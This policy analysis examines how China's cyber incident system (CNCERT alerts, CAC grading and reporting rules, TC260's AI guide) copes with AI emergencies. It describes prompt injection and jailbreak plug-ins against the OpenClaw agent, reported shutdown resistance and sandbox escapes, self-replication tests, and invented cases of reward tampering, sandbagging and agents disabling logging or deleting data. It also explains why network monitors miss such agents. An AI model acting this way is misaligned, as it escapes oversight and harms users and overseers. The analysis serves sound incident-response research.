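CNCERT has already issued alerts about AI agents, and its work on OpenClaw is the best evidence of what a cybersecurity body can do about them. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files, call outside services and install extensions. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT published a risk alert on the evening of 10 March 2026 calling the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile". At the time, downloads were surging and the big Chinese cloud platforms were offering one-click installation.

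The alert described four dangers. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page might hand over the user's system keys. *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software* (Zhang Jiahao, 2026) reports that some plug-ins were malicious and could steal keys or turn the computer into a tool for further attacks. Researchers had also published several serious flaws in the software itself. The fourth danger was accidental deletion of users' data, which can happen without an attacker.

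CNCERT's normal methods suit the first three well. The flaws were public, and analysts could analyze the plug-ins like any other malware. Many vulnerable installations answered requests from the open internet, so people could count them from outside. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, an analysis posted by a Chinese university's IT office, cites a count by the security company SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 exposed installations as of February 2026. It also reports at least 110 disclosed flaws by the end of that month, three of them with published attack code.

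CNCERT gave the usual advice for risky software. It told users to isolate the program, limit its permissions, control where plug-ins come from, install updates and stop storing keys as plain text in the computer's settings, according to etnet's *國家互聯網應急中心發OpenClaw風險提示* (2026). On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association issued separate guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). ThaiCERT, CNCERT's counterpart in Thailand, passed on CNCERT's warning within a week of its release in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) and pointed to the danger for finance and energy.

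The accidental deletions are closer to model misbehaviour, and CNCERT was right to include them, but it could only warn that they might happen. When an agent deletes a mailbox, an authorised program is using permissions its owner gave it, so nothing would trigger a network sensor. Limiting permissions reduces the damage but doesn't tell anyone that an agent has gone wrong.

The alert also came about four months after the software was released. MIIT's vulnerability database had published its own warning in February. The delay may be acceptable for a product that anyone can download and study, since outside researchers were finding the flaws in the meantime. Nobody outside the company would be finding flaws in an unreleased model.

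In June 2026 CNCERT issued another alert, on "skills", the plug-ins that give agents new abilities. *国家互联网应急中心预警：部分智能体Skills存在“越狱”攻击与恶意挖矿风险* describes one called godmode, which replaces a model's standing instructions, disguises the user's requests and tries several models at once to get answers they would normally refuse. Another uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. According to the alert, companies running large models can detect the abnormal requests and close the accounts behind them. CNCERT thanks Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, for technical support. All three build and host models, so CNCERT already has working contacts with developers, although here it used them to study plug-ins made by others.

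### What each kind of emergency looks like from outside

OpenClaw was a public product that ran on users' machines. The four kinds of AI emergency differ widely in what outsiders can see. The entries below are judgments about what each party could ordinarily see. An unusually careless attacker or an unusually cooperative company would change some of them.

| Kind of emergency | Signal outside the developer | CNCERT | Telecom or cloud provider | Victim | Outside evaluator | Developer |
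|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an AI service | Scanning, break-in traffic, large transfers of data, outages | Often, if the attacker uses known tools or servers | Often, from traffic and odd logins | Customers see an outage; the main victim is the developer | Perhaps a backdoor, by testing the model | Usually, though sometimes late |
| Misuse of a working model | Ordinary encrypted requests, then the fraud, malware or other harm | Malware or attacks that reach a network | That a customer uses the service | The harm, but rarely the model behind it | That the model can give such help | The requests and the answers |
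| Model misbehaviour inside the developer's systems | None, unless the model reaches an outside system | Only an attack on an outside network | Unusual use of rented computers | Nothing until the model harms someone outside | Bad tendencies, if it has access to the model | Test results, logs and reasoning traces |
| Harm from an open-weight model | Downloads, then whatever the copies do | Attacks and exposed installations | Copies on rented machines, but not on private ones | The harm | The model's abilities and weak safeguards | Download figures, but not how people use the copies |

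CNCERT does best on attacks against AI services, and it could also do well on part of the last row. If criminals used copies of an open-weight model to run a botnet, the infected machines would still need to receive orders, and analysts could look for them as they did for Fodcha. The analysts could fight the botnet without knowing a model was involved.

When someone misuses an AI system, different people hold different parts of the evidence, and they may never talk to each other. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write convincing messages for a bank fraud. The developer can read his requests but may not know that anyone lost money, and the victims don't know that a chatbot helped him. CNCERT might find his fake banking site and take it down but still miss that the same chatbot was helping fifty other fraudsters.

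### Why the traffic looks normal

Network monitoring cannot reveal that a model is deceiving its testers. The company runs the model on its own computers, where a testing program sends it questions and stores the answers. Honest and dishonest answers travel the same path and may be the same length. Even if the computers are in two cities, an outsider sees only encrypted traffic between two addresses belonging to the company. To find the deception, someone has to read the answers and compare them with the facts or with the model's own reasoning.

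A dangerous new capability is even less visible, because a model can have it without using it. A model that has learned to plan a cyberattack may spend its first weeks summarising contracts. Zhang and colleagues compare tests for dangerous capabilities to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity. The comparison is fair for the developer, which can test its model as often as it likes. It works less well for the state, which can place a seismic station almost anywhere in China and detect a tremor without the landowner's permission, but generally needs access from the developer to test a model.

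Agents do produce traffic when they search the web, download software and call outside services. Most of it is encrypted, so an observer on the network sees the addresses, the timing, the volume and usually the name of the site. Suppose an agent fixing a program downloads a file from GitHub, a popular site where programmers share code, and later connects again to post a password it was not supposed to have. From outside, both visits are short encrypted connections to GitHub, similar to those the company's human engineers make all day.

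Signatures don't help here, because GitHub is not on lists of malicious sites. Unusual behaviour is also difficult to spot, because an agent that books travel in the morning and repairs databases in the afternoon has no settled routine. Attackers already benefit from defenders' trust in popular services. A 360 Netlab post describes Specter, a botnet that abused a legitimate DNS provider in a way that involved GitHub's domain name. The post describes using threat intelligence as a constant balance between missed attacks and false alarms, with lists of trusted sites as one way to avoid false alarms.

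Network monitoring would reveal some misbehaviour. If an agent started scanning thousands of outside computers for weaknesses, it would look like any other attacker, and CNCERT should notice. An attempt to copy the model elsewhere might also stand out, because frontier models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and needs more than two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second. A flow record would show a transfer of that size but not whether the company had planned it, and AI companies routinely move models between data centres. A password or a set of stolen instructions might take up only a few hundred bytes, so its size would not make the transfer stand out.

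In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, described frontier models that had bypassed sandboxes and gained unauthorised access to real systems outside, Global Times reported. She also said that the opacity of AI algorithms makes their faults hard to identify and correct. The break-ins may have left traffic that a network sensor could detect, but what the models did inside the sandboxes would have been in the developers' records.

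### Why more sensors would mean more false alarms

Monitoring more traffic may not solve China's problem, because bad events are so rare that even an accurate detector searching a very large volume of traffic would produce mostly false alarms. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

A national sensor examines one billion flows, of which 1,000 come from an attack or a misbehaving agent. It catches 99 per cent of the bad flows and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the good ones. A developer's monitor has the same error rates but examines one million agent sessions, of which 100 are bad.

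| | National sensor | Developer's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Events examined | 1,000,000,000 flows | 1,000,000 sessions |
| Bad events | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bad events caught | 990 | 99 |
| Good events wrongly flagged | About 100,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1% | About 50% |

The national sensor raises about 101,000 alarms, of which about 100,000 are false. The developer's monitor raises about 199, of which 99 are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the national sensor's alarms take nearly 17,000 hours and the developer's take about 33.

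The two detectors are equally good, and the gap comes from how common bad events are. In the example, one flow in a million is bad, compared with one session in ten thousand. If only one of the million sessions were bad, about 1 per cent of the developer's alarms would be real too. The developer would still be better off, with about 100 alarms to check and the ability to read what the agent did in each session. An analyst with flow records has only addresses and byte counts, and may not be able to tell a real alarm from a false one even after ten minutes.

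Signatures for known malware can have error rates well below one in ten thousand. Malicious network flows also tend to come in groups, so an analyst who finds 5,000 machines contacting one strange server has a single problem to investigate. Security teams already group and filter the many alarms set off by web crawlers and routine scanning. These methods work for botnets but help much less with a single agent that makes a few ordinary-looking connections.

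The example may also overstate how well the developer can detect bad sessions. A monitor would have to be very good to catch 99 per cent of them, and a model that can tell when it is being monitored might behave better then. The developer could also be looking for the wrong thing. Its advantage is that it has the relevant records and can search them again once it learns what to look for.

### Who besides the developer can see inside

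Several kinds of outsider can see part of what an AI model does. People who doubt the cyber system's value for AI often say that only the developer can, which is close to true for models under development but overstated for models in general.

Cloud providers can see how customers use their machines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could watch their computing clusters, with help from the authorities, for signs of a rogue model copying itself, and could cut off its hardware. A provider might notice an account that suddenly starts hundreds of machines or receives a huge file from an unfamiliar address. It would normally not read what a customer's model is writing, and its commercial customers would object if it did. A further problem in China is that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance run large clouds and also develop models, so for some of the most important models the cloud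 provider is also the developer.

Outside evaluators have found misbehaviour that a developer might have preferred to keep quiet. Palisade researchers, who did not work for OpenAI, caught its o3 model resisting shutdown, and CAICT, also an outsider, rated Chinese companies' code-writing models. An evaluator with enough access can find out that a model tends to lie or evade controls, but generally not whether it did so on a particular day during an internal project, when it had access to company files and nobody was testing it. Evaluators also usually get a model close to its release, when the developer may already have been using it for months.

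Users of open-weight models have the most access. They can save every answer and any reasoning the model writes out, and they can examine its parameters directly. Thousands of researchers may study a DeepSeek or Qwen model within days of its release, and if it tends to evade instructions, one of them may well find out before any official does. But they can study only the finished product, and cannot see the training run, the versions the company discarded or the agents its own engineers use every day.

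Most companies tell the public less than they could about what they find. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks without publishing the results. Unless the company shared them privately, CNCERT could have monitored every connection into and out of its offices without learning how the models did.

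## How severity is graded and what response follows

When a Chinese network operator discovers an incident, it must grade the severity using the guide that the CAC attached to its 2025 reporting rules. The grade decides whether the operator must tell the authorities and who takes charge of the response. The guide works well for failed services and leaked data, but it is much less useful for a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

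### The thresholds in the reporting rules

Each of the top three grades starts with a general description. A particularly major incident, for example, can be one in which important networks suffer "particularly severe system damage". A list of typical conditions follows, most with a numerical threshold, and an incident that meets any one normally gets the grade. The figures below are minimums and come from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a law firm's English version of the guide.

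| Condition | Particularly major | Major | Relatively large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or key news website down | 24 hours (provincial government, central news) | 6 hours (city government, provincial news) | 2 hours (city government, provincial news) |
| Critical infrastructure down entirely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure down | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
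| Share of population affected | 50% of a province | 50% of a city | 30% of a city |
| People whose daily life suffers | 10 million | 10 million (probably a slip for 1 million) | 100,000 |
| People whose personal records leak | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct financial loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |

A general incident falls below these levels but still poses "a certain threat" or has some impact. It has no numerical thresholds of its own, and the operator does not have to report it.

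The repeated 10 million must be a mistake somewhere. An incident that disrupts the lives of 10 million people already qualifies as particularly major, so the same threshold is redundant one grade lower. The 2023 draft of the guide had 1 million there, which makes sense. Under the printed figure, a power cut that hit five million people across many cities would get the same grade as one that hit 100,000.

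The CAC changed other figures on purpose between the draft and the final version. It tightened the thresholds for a total stoppage of critical infrastructure, cutting the minimum duration from two hours to one for a major incident and from 30 minutes to ten for a relatively large one. It relaxed the population shares, which had been 30 per cent of a province or city for the top two grades and 10 per cent of a city for the next. The figures for leaked records and financial loss stayed the same. The draft counted only failures of utilities, fuel, heating and transport as disrupting daily life, and the final version added medical care and shopping. Shopping in China mostly happens on phones, so the CAC seems to have had online services in mind.

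Some conditions depend on judgment. A leak of "important data", a legal category for data that could endanger national security or the public, can fall into any of the top three grades depending on how serious the threat is. Other conditions depend on view counts. If hackers alter a government site, a news site or an online platform to show illegal content, ten thousand views make the incident relatively large and a million make it particularly major. These thresholds are low for the Chinese internet, and they show how much the CAC cares about political content compared with, say, stolen money.

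The theft of a frontier model would be hard to grade. The model's parameters would count as important data only if officials decided that they did. Training a frontier model costs far more than 100 million yuan, so the theft would fall in the top grade if the training cost counted as a direct loss. But the developer would still have a copy of the model, so its lawyers could argue that it had lost very little.

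### TC260's guide for generative AI

TC260 published its emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, the same month the CAC issued its reporting rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, TC260 wrote the guide to help companies carry out the 2023 rules on generative AI. It is for the companies that provide these services and the government departments that respond to incidents. Unlike the reporting rules, it is voluntary.

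TC260's guide sorts AI incidents into ten categories, which Zhang and colleagues trace to GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. Analysts using the standard sort incidents by their causes, threats, methods of attack and harms, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The CAC's grading guide draws on the same standard, according to China Law Library. The standard replaced a 2007 document on classifying information security incidents, so both guides build on work that began 15 years before ChatGPT's release.

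Summaries of the guide focus mostly on three of its ten categories, namely harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* gives examples of each. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data, while cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service until it stops. Harmful content covers the illegal and offensive material that Chinese AI standards already list, but TC260 also gives the example of a model "sharing cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques". This goes further than the reporting rules, because a chatbot can explain how to break into a bank without damaging any computer. The system therefore covers misuse of a working model, at least in part.

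The guide has four levels, with Level 1 the most serious. The level depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the seriousness of business losses, and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Examples include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security at Level 1 and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at Level 2. In the December 2024 draft, a manipulated model that disrupted public safety could also be Level 1, according to *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024). Companies should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and can report Level 4 incidents as routine.

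The guide's advice on monitoring suits misbehaving models better than its severity levels do. TC260 wants providers to monitor system traffic and the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. CNCERT cannot see that model data from the network. But a provider that finds its model lying to engineers would still have to grade the problem by damage to a service, business loss or social harm. Concordia AI finds no mention of loss of control in the guide, though it expects the procedures to build skills that companies could later use for more dangerous failures. I see no reason to doubt this, since a company with a response team and regular drills is better prepared for any emergency.

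### Four invented events

The two guides give sensible results for familiar kinds of incidents but odd ones for problems specific to frontier AI. The grades below are judgments, because both guides are open to interpretation.

| Event | Grade under the reporting rules | Level under TC260's guide |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is down for six hours | General, or higher if it disrupts enough lives or costs enough money | Probably 4 or 3 |
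| A company leaks 1.2 million users' records | Relatively large | Probably 3, or 2 if the records are sensitive |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, with no loss | None | Probably none |
| A pre-release test shows that a model gives serious help with biological weapons | None | Probably none |

The grade of a chatbot outage depends on who was using the chatbot. The limits on hours apply to government sites, news sites and critical infrastructure, so a small company's poetry chatbot could be offline for a week without meeting them. An outage of a chatbot that 100,000 people rely on for work might reach the relatively large grade. If a power company ran its control room on the same model, and the failure stopped the company's main functions for six hours, the incident would be major. Grading should work this way, because the same fault does more harm in some places than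 in others.

The leak is the easiest case to grade. Because 1.2 million falls between 1 million and 10 million, the incident is relatively large and the company must report it. TC260's guide might put it one grade higher, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. MIIT has a separate four-grade emergency plan for data incidents in industry and information technology. Under that plan, harm to individuals' lawful rights is enough to make an event a data security incident. If the company's data falls within MIIT's field, the company may have to grade the leak again.

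In the third event, an agent finds a weakness in its sandbox and tries to copy itself to a rented server, but a firewall stops it. Such an attempt is quite plausible. Concordia AI describes a test by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, in which over half of 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". In one scenario, the researchers were cutting the resources the model ran on. The invented attempt damaged nothing and affected nobody outside, so it meets neither part of the definition of a cybersecurity incident.

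Leaving blocked attacks ungraded makes sense for ordinary attacks, because firewalls stop them constantly and an emergency centre that graded each one would have little time for other work. A blocked AI agent is different because the developer has learned something about its own model. An outside attacker who fails may go away, but the model will still have the same tendencies, perhaps in thousands of copies, and the firewall may have a gap next time.

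The fourth event is probably the most serious, though it barely counts as an event. The model did what its testers asked and every computer worked, but the company now knows that its model could help someone make a pathogen. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which TC260's guide supports, do not apply to research that a company has not offered to the public in China. If the company released the model and a user obtained the same help, that could be a harmful content incident under the guide. Before release, a grade would have to be based on what the model can do, as in systems with capability thresholds.

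### How far the catch-all clauses reach

Defenders of the grading guide would point out that its numbers are only typical conditions. Each of the top three grades also covers other incidents that threaten or affect national security, social order, economic development or the public interest, and the general grade covers incidents that pose "a certain threat". Because these clauses include threats, officials can grade an incident by what it could have done. On this view, a frontier model that tries to escape clearly threatens the public interest, so officials could grade the incident even though the guide has no number for it.

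This reply works for some events. Suppose the agent gets out, logs into another company's server with a stolen password and reads a few files before engineers stop it 20 minutes later. The loss is tiny, far below every threshold. But the agent has harmed an outside system, and an official could reasonably call the intrusion a serious threat and grade it major. Without the catch-all clause, the intrusion would be a general incident that nobody had to report. The clause is therefore useful whenever a model could easily have done far more damage than it did.

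The clause covers only "other *cybersecurity incidents*", so it doesn't apply to the blocked attempt or the weapons test. It applies only to events that have already caused harm and had an adverse effect. A threat can raise an incident from general to major, but it cannot make an event an incident.

The Chinese wording may limit the clause further. The 2023 draft separates the threat and the impact with only a list comma, so a cautious reader could conclude that an incident must involve both. Morgan Lewis translates the final text with "or", which is the more natural reading.

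The CAC could stretch its own definition. Officials might decide that an escape attempt harms the sandbox, which is an information system, and that the existence of such a model adversely affects the country. Chinese regulators often read broad terms broadly. But the company grades the incident first, so the initial grade depends on how its engineers and lawyers read the rules at the time. With no numerical threshold to apply, they would have to declare their own product a threat to national security because of an attempt that did no damage. The heavier penalties for late or missing reports apply only when the delay or omission leads to significant consequences, and a blocked attempt has none.

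*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes one way to fill the gap. A near miss would be grounds for an alert if it revealed a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries. Reviewers would also check whether an event is part of a pattern. The CAC's guide has operators grade incidents one at a time, so if ten companies each blocked an escape, all ten events would go ungraded.

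### What a grade sets in motion

Each severity grade has a matching warning color. Red means that officials expect a particularly major incident, and orange, yellow and blue correspond to the lower grades in descending order. Officials issue warnings before an incident, so no loss has to occur first.

This makes warnings more useful for AI than grades are. If a developer reported its agent's blocked escape, the authorities could issue a yellow warning to other companies running similar agents, even though the escape itself had no grade. The weapons test would be harder to fit in, because it shows a higher epidemic risk but little about the risk to networks. Health and public security officials would need that warning, and the cyber authorities would have no obvious reason to send it to them.

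An incident's grade affects who commands the response. The most serious incidents go to a national emergency headquarters, while less serious ones mostly stay with a province, a city or the ministry in charge of the sector. An MIIT leading group commands the response to data incidents in the ministry's own field, under the national mechanism that coordinates data security. In both arrangements, more senior officials become involved as the damage grows.

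Tying the response to the size of the damage makes sense for floods and outages, since a county can handle a broken web server without involving Beijing. It suits a misbehaving model less well, because the best time to act is while the damage is still small. An agent that has copied itself to one outside machine is a minor incident under every numerical threshold in the guide. By the time its copies have caused 100 million yuan in losses, the headquarters may have thousands of machines to find. The catch-all clause could bring in senior officials earlier, if someone at the company or the local office recognised what was happening.

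The authorities' powers are strongest against threats that travel over networks. Article 57 requires operators to remove the danger, which would typically mean isolating infected machines, blocking addresses and fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. The State Council can also approve restrictions on communications across a region.

If an agent were attacking outside computers, these powers would help a great deal. Telecom companies could block its addresses, and the developer could disconnect the machines running it. It would make little difference that the attacker was an AI, because it would send the same kind of traffic as a human attacker. But a regional shutdown would rarely make sense, because an agent can run in one province and attack in another, and cutting off millions of people to stop one company's model would do more harm than most models could.

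### Stopping a model, a training run or an agent

Other AI emergencies call for actions that have no close equivalent in network defence. The simplest is withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can switch it off or restore an earlier version in minutes, and users lose access at once. TC260's guide lists suspending the service and retraining the model as ways to contain an incident, and providers are to test the service during recovery. Officials could probably require a suspension under Article 57 once an incident had occurred. But withdrawal is difficult because banks and hospitals may have built the model into their own work, and switching it off could cause a second incident with its own severity grade.

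Stopping a training run is less familiar to the cyber authorities. Training happens on thousands of chips inside a data centre and doesn't need the public internet, so cutting the connection wouldn't stop it. Someone would have to know the run exists and tell the company's engineers to stop it. The run isn't a service, has no users and may not have broken anything. Article 57's duty to remove the danger might cover stopping a run, but only after an incident. Stopping the run would not destroy the model, because engineers save copies throughout, so somebody would have to decide which copies were safe to keep.

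Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation with close ties to the CAC. The report proposes international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. It is not law, but its ideas could influence the CAC, and they are closer to what a frontier AI emergency needs than anything in the grading guide.

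An agent's permissions complicate the response. An agent that manages someone's work might hold keys to a mailbox, a code store, a payment account and several cloud services, each run by a different company. Disconnecting the user's computer stops the agent only if it runs there. If it runs in the cloud, it can keep working. The reliable remedy is to cancel every key, which CNCERT cannot do itself and must leave to the owner and the service providers. They also need the agent's logs to check whether it has created new accounts or passed a key to another agent. CNCERT's advice on OpenClaw to limit permissions in advance helps because it leaves fewer keys to cancel.

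An AI agent can also act faster than any government could respond. It can use a stolen password in a second, while an ordinary company has up to four hours to report a relatively large incident. The first response therefore has to be automatic or come from the developer's own staff. The cyber system already works this way for ransomware, where the victim unplugs the machine before telling anyone. For AI, much depends on whether the developer has prepared a way to stop its models and is willing to use it.

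### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of these measures depend on somebody controlling the model, and nobody does once its developer has published the weights (the model's parameters, saved as files). A copy can run without contacting the developer, even on a machine with no internet connection. The developer can delete the files from its page, but that stops only new downloads from that page. People who already have the files can keep them, share them or put them on another site.

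*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, warns that others can also fine-tune a released model, meaning train it a little further on new examples, to get around its safeguards. A safer version from the developer doesn't help, because a criminal has no reason to install it. In the cyber system, an update usually repairs a flaw because users want the flaw gone.

An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released, but neither could the ransomware of May 2017, and CNCERT responded to that by telling people how to protect their computers. The same approach would work against a model that helps criminals write malware, since the authorities could repair the flaws that the malware uses and shut down the servers that control it. It would not work against a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because an emergency centre could not distribute protection against a disease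 within days, as it can with a software patch.

Chinese developers often give up the power to withdraw a model by releasing its weights. Scientific American reports that Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It planned to release the full weights by 27 July. Before that release, Moonshot could have ended an emergency by shutting down its own service. Afterwards, the model would be running on other people's machines, and shutting down Moonshot's servers would mainly affect its paying customers.

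Modified copies of a model also make severity harder to grade and a response harder to enforce. Other developers can build their own models on Alibaba's Qwen, for example. If Qwen turned out to have a dangerous flaw, some of these models would have it and others might not. Chinese authorities can give orders to Alibaba, but not to a developer in Brazil who has built on Qwen.

Beijing has reasons to accept this. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), government support has played a substantial part in the success of China's open-weight models, which people now use around the world. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that open releases have improved the standing of Chinese technology while American companies keep their models closed. It concludes that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable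 risk. A *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts, summarised by Concordia AI, says that Chinese rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt open-sourcing. The article, whose writers include a DeepSeek employee, nevertheless suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse.

Precautions have to be taken before a model is released. Concordia AI reports that researchers at South China University of Technology have tried to make tampering self-defeating. They train a model to answer harmful requests with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. An attacker who then fine-tunes the model to obey such requests damages its ability to follow any instructions. The method would have to work against attackers with more time and money than the researchers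 had, and it does nothing about models that are already public.

Staged release is a more modest precaution. A developer first offers a model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models. During the first stage, the developer can still withdraw the model, so suspending the service remains an option in an emergency.

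## Who must report, to whom and about what

Officials can order a company to suspend a model only if they know something has gone wrong with it, and they mostly depend on the company to tell them about events inside it. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set out who must report an incident, how quickly and to which office. Chinese AI developers must follow them, but some of the events officials would most want to hear about are not incidents under the measures.

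### The reporting chain

Network operators must report incidents. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains that Chinese law defines a network as almost any system of computers that collects, stores or transmits information. An AI company that owned a training cluster would therefore be an operator even if it had no customers yet.

The CAC's measures add little to operators' existing duties beyond a procedure with deadlines. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the main duties come from the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In published answers to journalists, the CAC said that prompt reports help officials contain the damage, and that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India already required them.

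| Operator | Whom it tells | Time limit | Next step if the incident is major or particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The regulator that protects its sector, and the police | 1 hour | The regulator tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government body | Its own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
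| Any other operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour and informs other provincial departments |

Most AI developers belong in the last row. If one has a major incident, the CAC in Beijing should know within five hours, compared with an hour and a half for a power grid. The CAC's account gives no deadline for passing on a relatively large incident, so the report could stay in the province for some time. Companies must also follow any reporting rules in their own industry and report suspected crimes to the police.

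Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report incidents of the lowest grade, called general incidents. Zhong Lun says they need not. Latham & Watkins says in *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* that the deadlines apply to every grade. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the measures do not explain how to report a general incident. Zhong Lun's reading fits the text better, because the article that sets the deadlines names only the top three grades. If Latham & Watkins were right, a company would have to report even minor harm by an AI agent, as long as the harm had some negative effect on society.

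The company must report its name, the affected system, when and where the incident happened, how serious it is and what the company has done about it. It must also describe how the situation may develop, the probable cause, its next steps, the help it needs and how it has preserved the evidence. Investigators want leads such as the likely attacker, and how and through which flaws the attacker got in. After a ransomware attack, the company must also report the ransom demanded, the payment method and the deadline.

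Few companies could provide all this in four hours, so a company may send the basic facts first and the rest later. In China Law Library's translation, the limit for the rest is 24 hours, while Zhong Lun describes only a duty to follow up promptly. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must send a final report on the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it learned.

The list of contents suits reports of break-ins. If an AI agent went wrong, officials would need to know which model it used, what permissions it held, what its logs showed and whether other copies were doing the same thing. A conscientious company could include this under the probable cause or "other" information, but nothing on the list would prompt a less conscientious one to do so.

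The CAC takes reports by telephone on 12387 and through a website, a WeChat mini-program, CNCERT's WeChat account, email and fax. The website and email address are on CNCERT's domain. Anyone can use these channels, and the measures encourage organisations and individuals to report serious incidents. A worried engineer at an AI company could therefore ring 12387, but none of the measures' fourteen articles would protect her from retaliation by her employer.

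Operators' contracts with firms that provide them with security, maintenance or other services must also require those firms to tell the operator about any incident they detect and to help with its report. A bank that rents a model from an AI developer could try to use this clause to learn about problems with the model. However, the clause covers incidents on the bank's systems, so the developer could reasonably not report what the same model had done in the developer's laboratory.

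### Penalties and leniency

The measures contain no fines of their own. Officials punish late or missing reports under existing laws, and more heavily if a delay, omission or lie leads to serious harm. Zhong Lun warns that a breach may also violate the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover and bans on managers holding senior posts. Government offices that fail to follow the measures are also accountable.

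A company may receive a lighter punishment, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. According to Zhong Lun, all four conditions must be met, and officials have discretion over each case. A company that reported promptly but failed to contain the harm would not clearly qualify. Requiring companies to reduce the harm is harsh for AI developers, who may not yet know how to contain the new kinds of failure that officials most need to hear about.

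Leniency also gives companies no reason to report near misses, because they face no penalty for staying silent about events they have no duty to report. Reporting a near miss can lead to consequences such as inspections and a delayed release, while silence usually has none.

### Unlawful content and flaws in products

Article 14 of the 2023 rules on generative AI places further duties on AI companies that serve the public. A provider that finds unlawful content must stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further) and report to the authorities. If the provider finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities.

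This duty goes further than the cybersecurity measures because it has no severity threshold and does not require damage to a network. A provider that caught someone using its chatbot to plan a poisoning would have to report that person even if no network was damaged. The duty also falls on the right party, since the provider has both the requests and the answers.

But the duty covers only unlawful content and illegal use. It does not apply when a model lies to its engineers about whether it has finished a task, because the lie is not unlawful. It also does not apply to unreleased models, which the 2023 rules exclude.

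Another rule comes closer to covering near misses. Since January 2025, the Network Data Security Management Regulations have required companies to report, within 24 hours, risks in network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins points out that these risks include security defects and vulnerabilities that have not yet caused harm.

If a developer discovers that its public coding agent will hand over passwords when a web page contains a certain phrase, and many companies use the agent, the developer could owe a report before anyone has exploited the flaw. A tendency to resist shutdown would be harder to classify as a security defect. A model in training is not obviously a product or a service, because nobody outside the company is using it.

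### When a model misbehaves in private

If a model misbehaves inside its developer's systems and harms nobody else, whether the developer must report it depends more on the damage done than on how dangerous the behavior was.

Suppose a model learns during training to raise its score by tampering with the program that marks its answers. Engineers notice after a month and abandon the run. The model has harmed an information system, and the wasted computing could easily cost 5 million yuan, the minimum direct loss for a relatively large incident. If officials accepted that the loss also counted as harm to the economy, the company would have four hours to report the incident. If the engineers had noticed on the first day, the company would have lost very little and would not have had to report, even though the model had learned the same behavior.

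A model might detect that it is being tested and hide how good it is at hacking. No system has been damaged and no data have leaked, so the company has nothing to report.

Misbehaviour during internal use is more likely to cause damage, because companies give agents access to real files and accounts. To finish a job faster, an agent might switch off the software that records its actions. If engineers restore the records within an hour, the event has no effect on society and the company need not report it. If the agent also wiped a database and stopped a service that 100,000 people depended on, the company would probably have to report the outage. The report would have to include the probable cause, but the company could truthfully call it a software fault if it preferred not to discuss its model.

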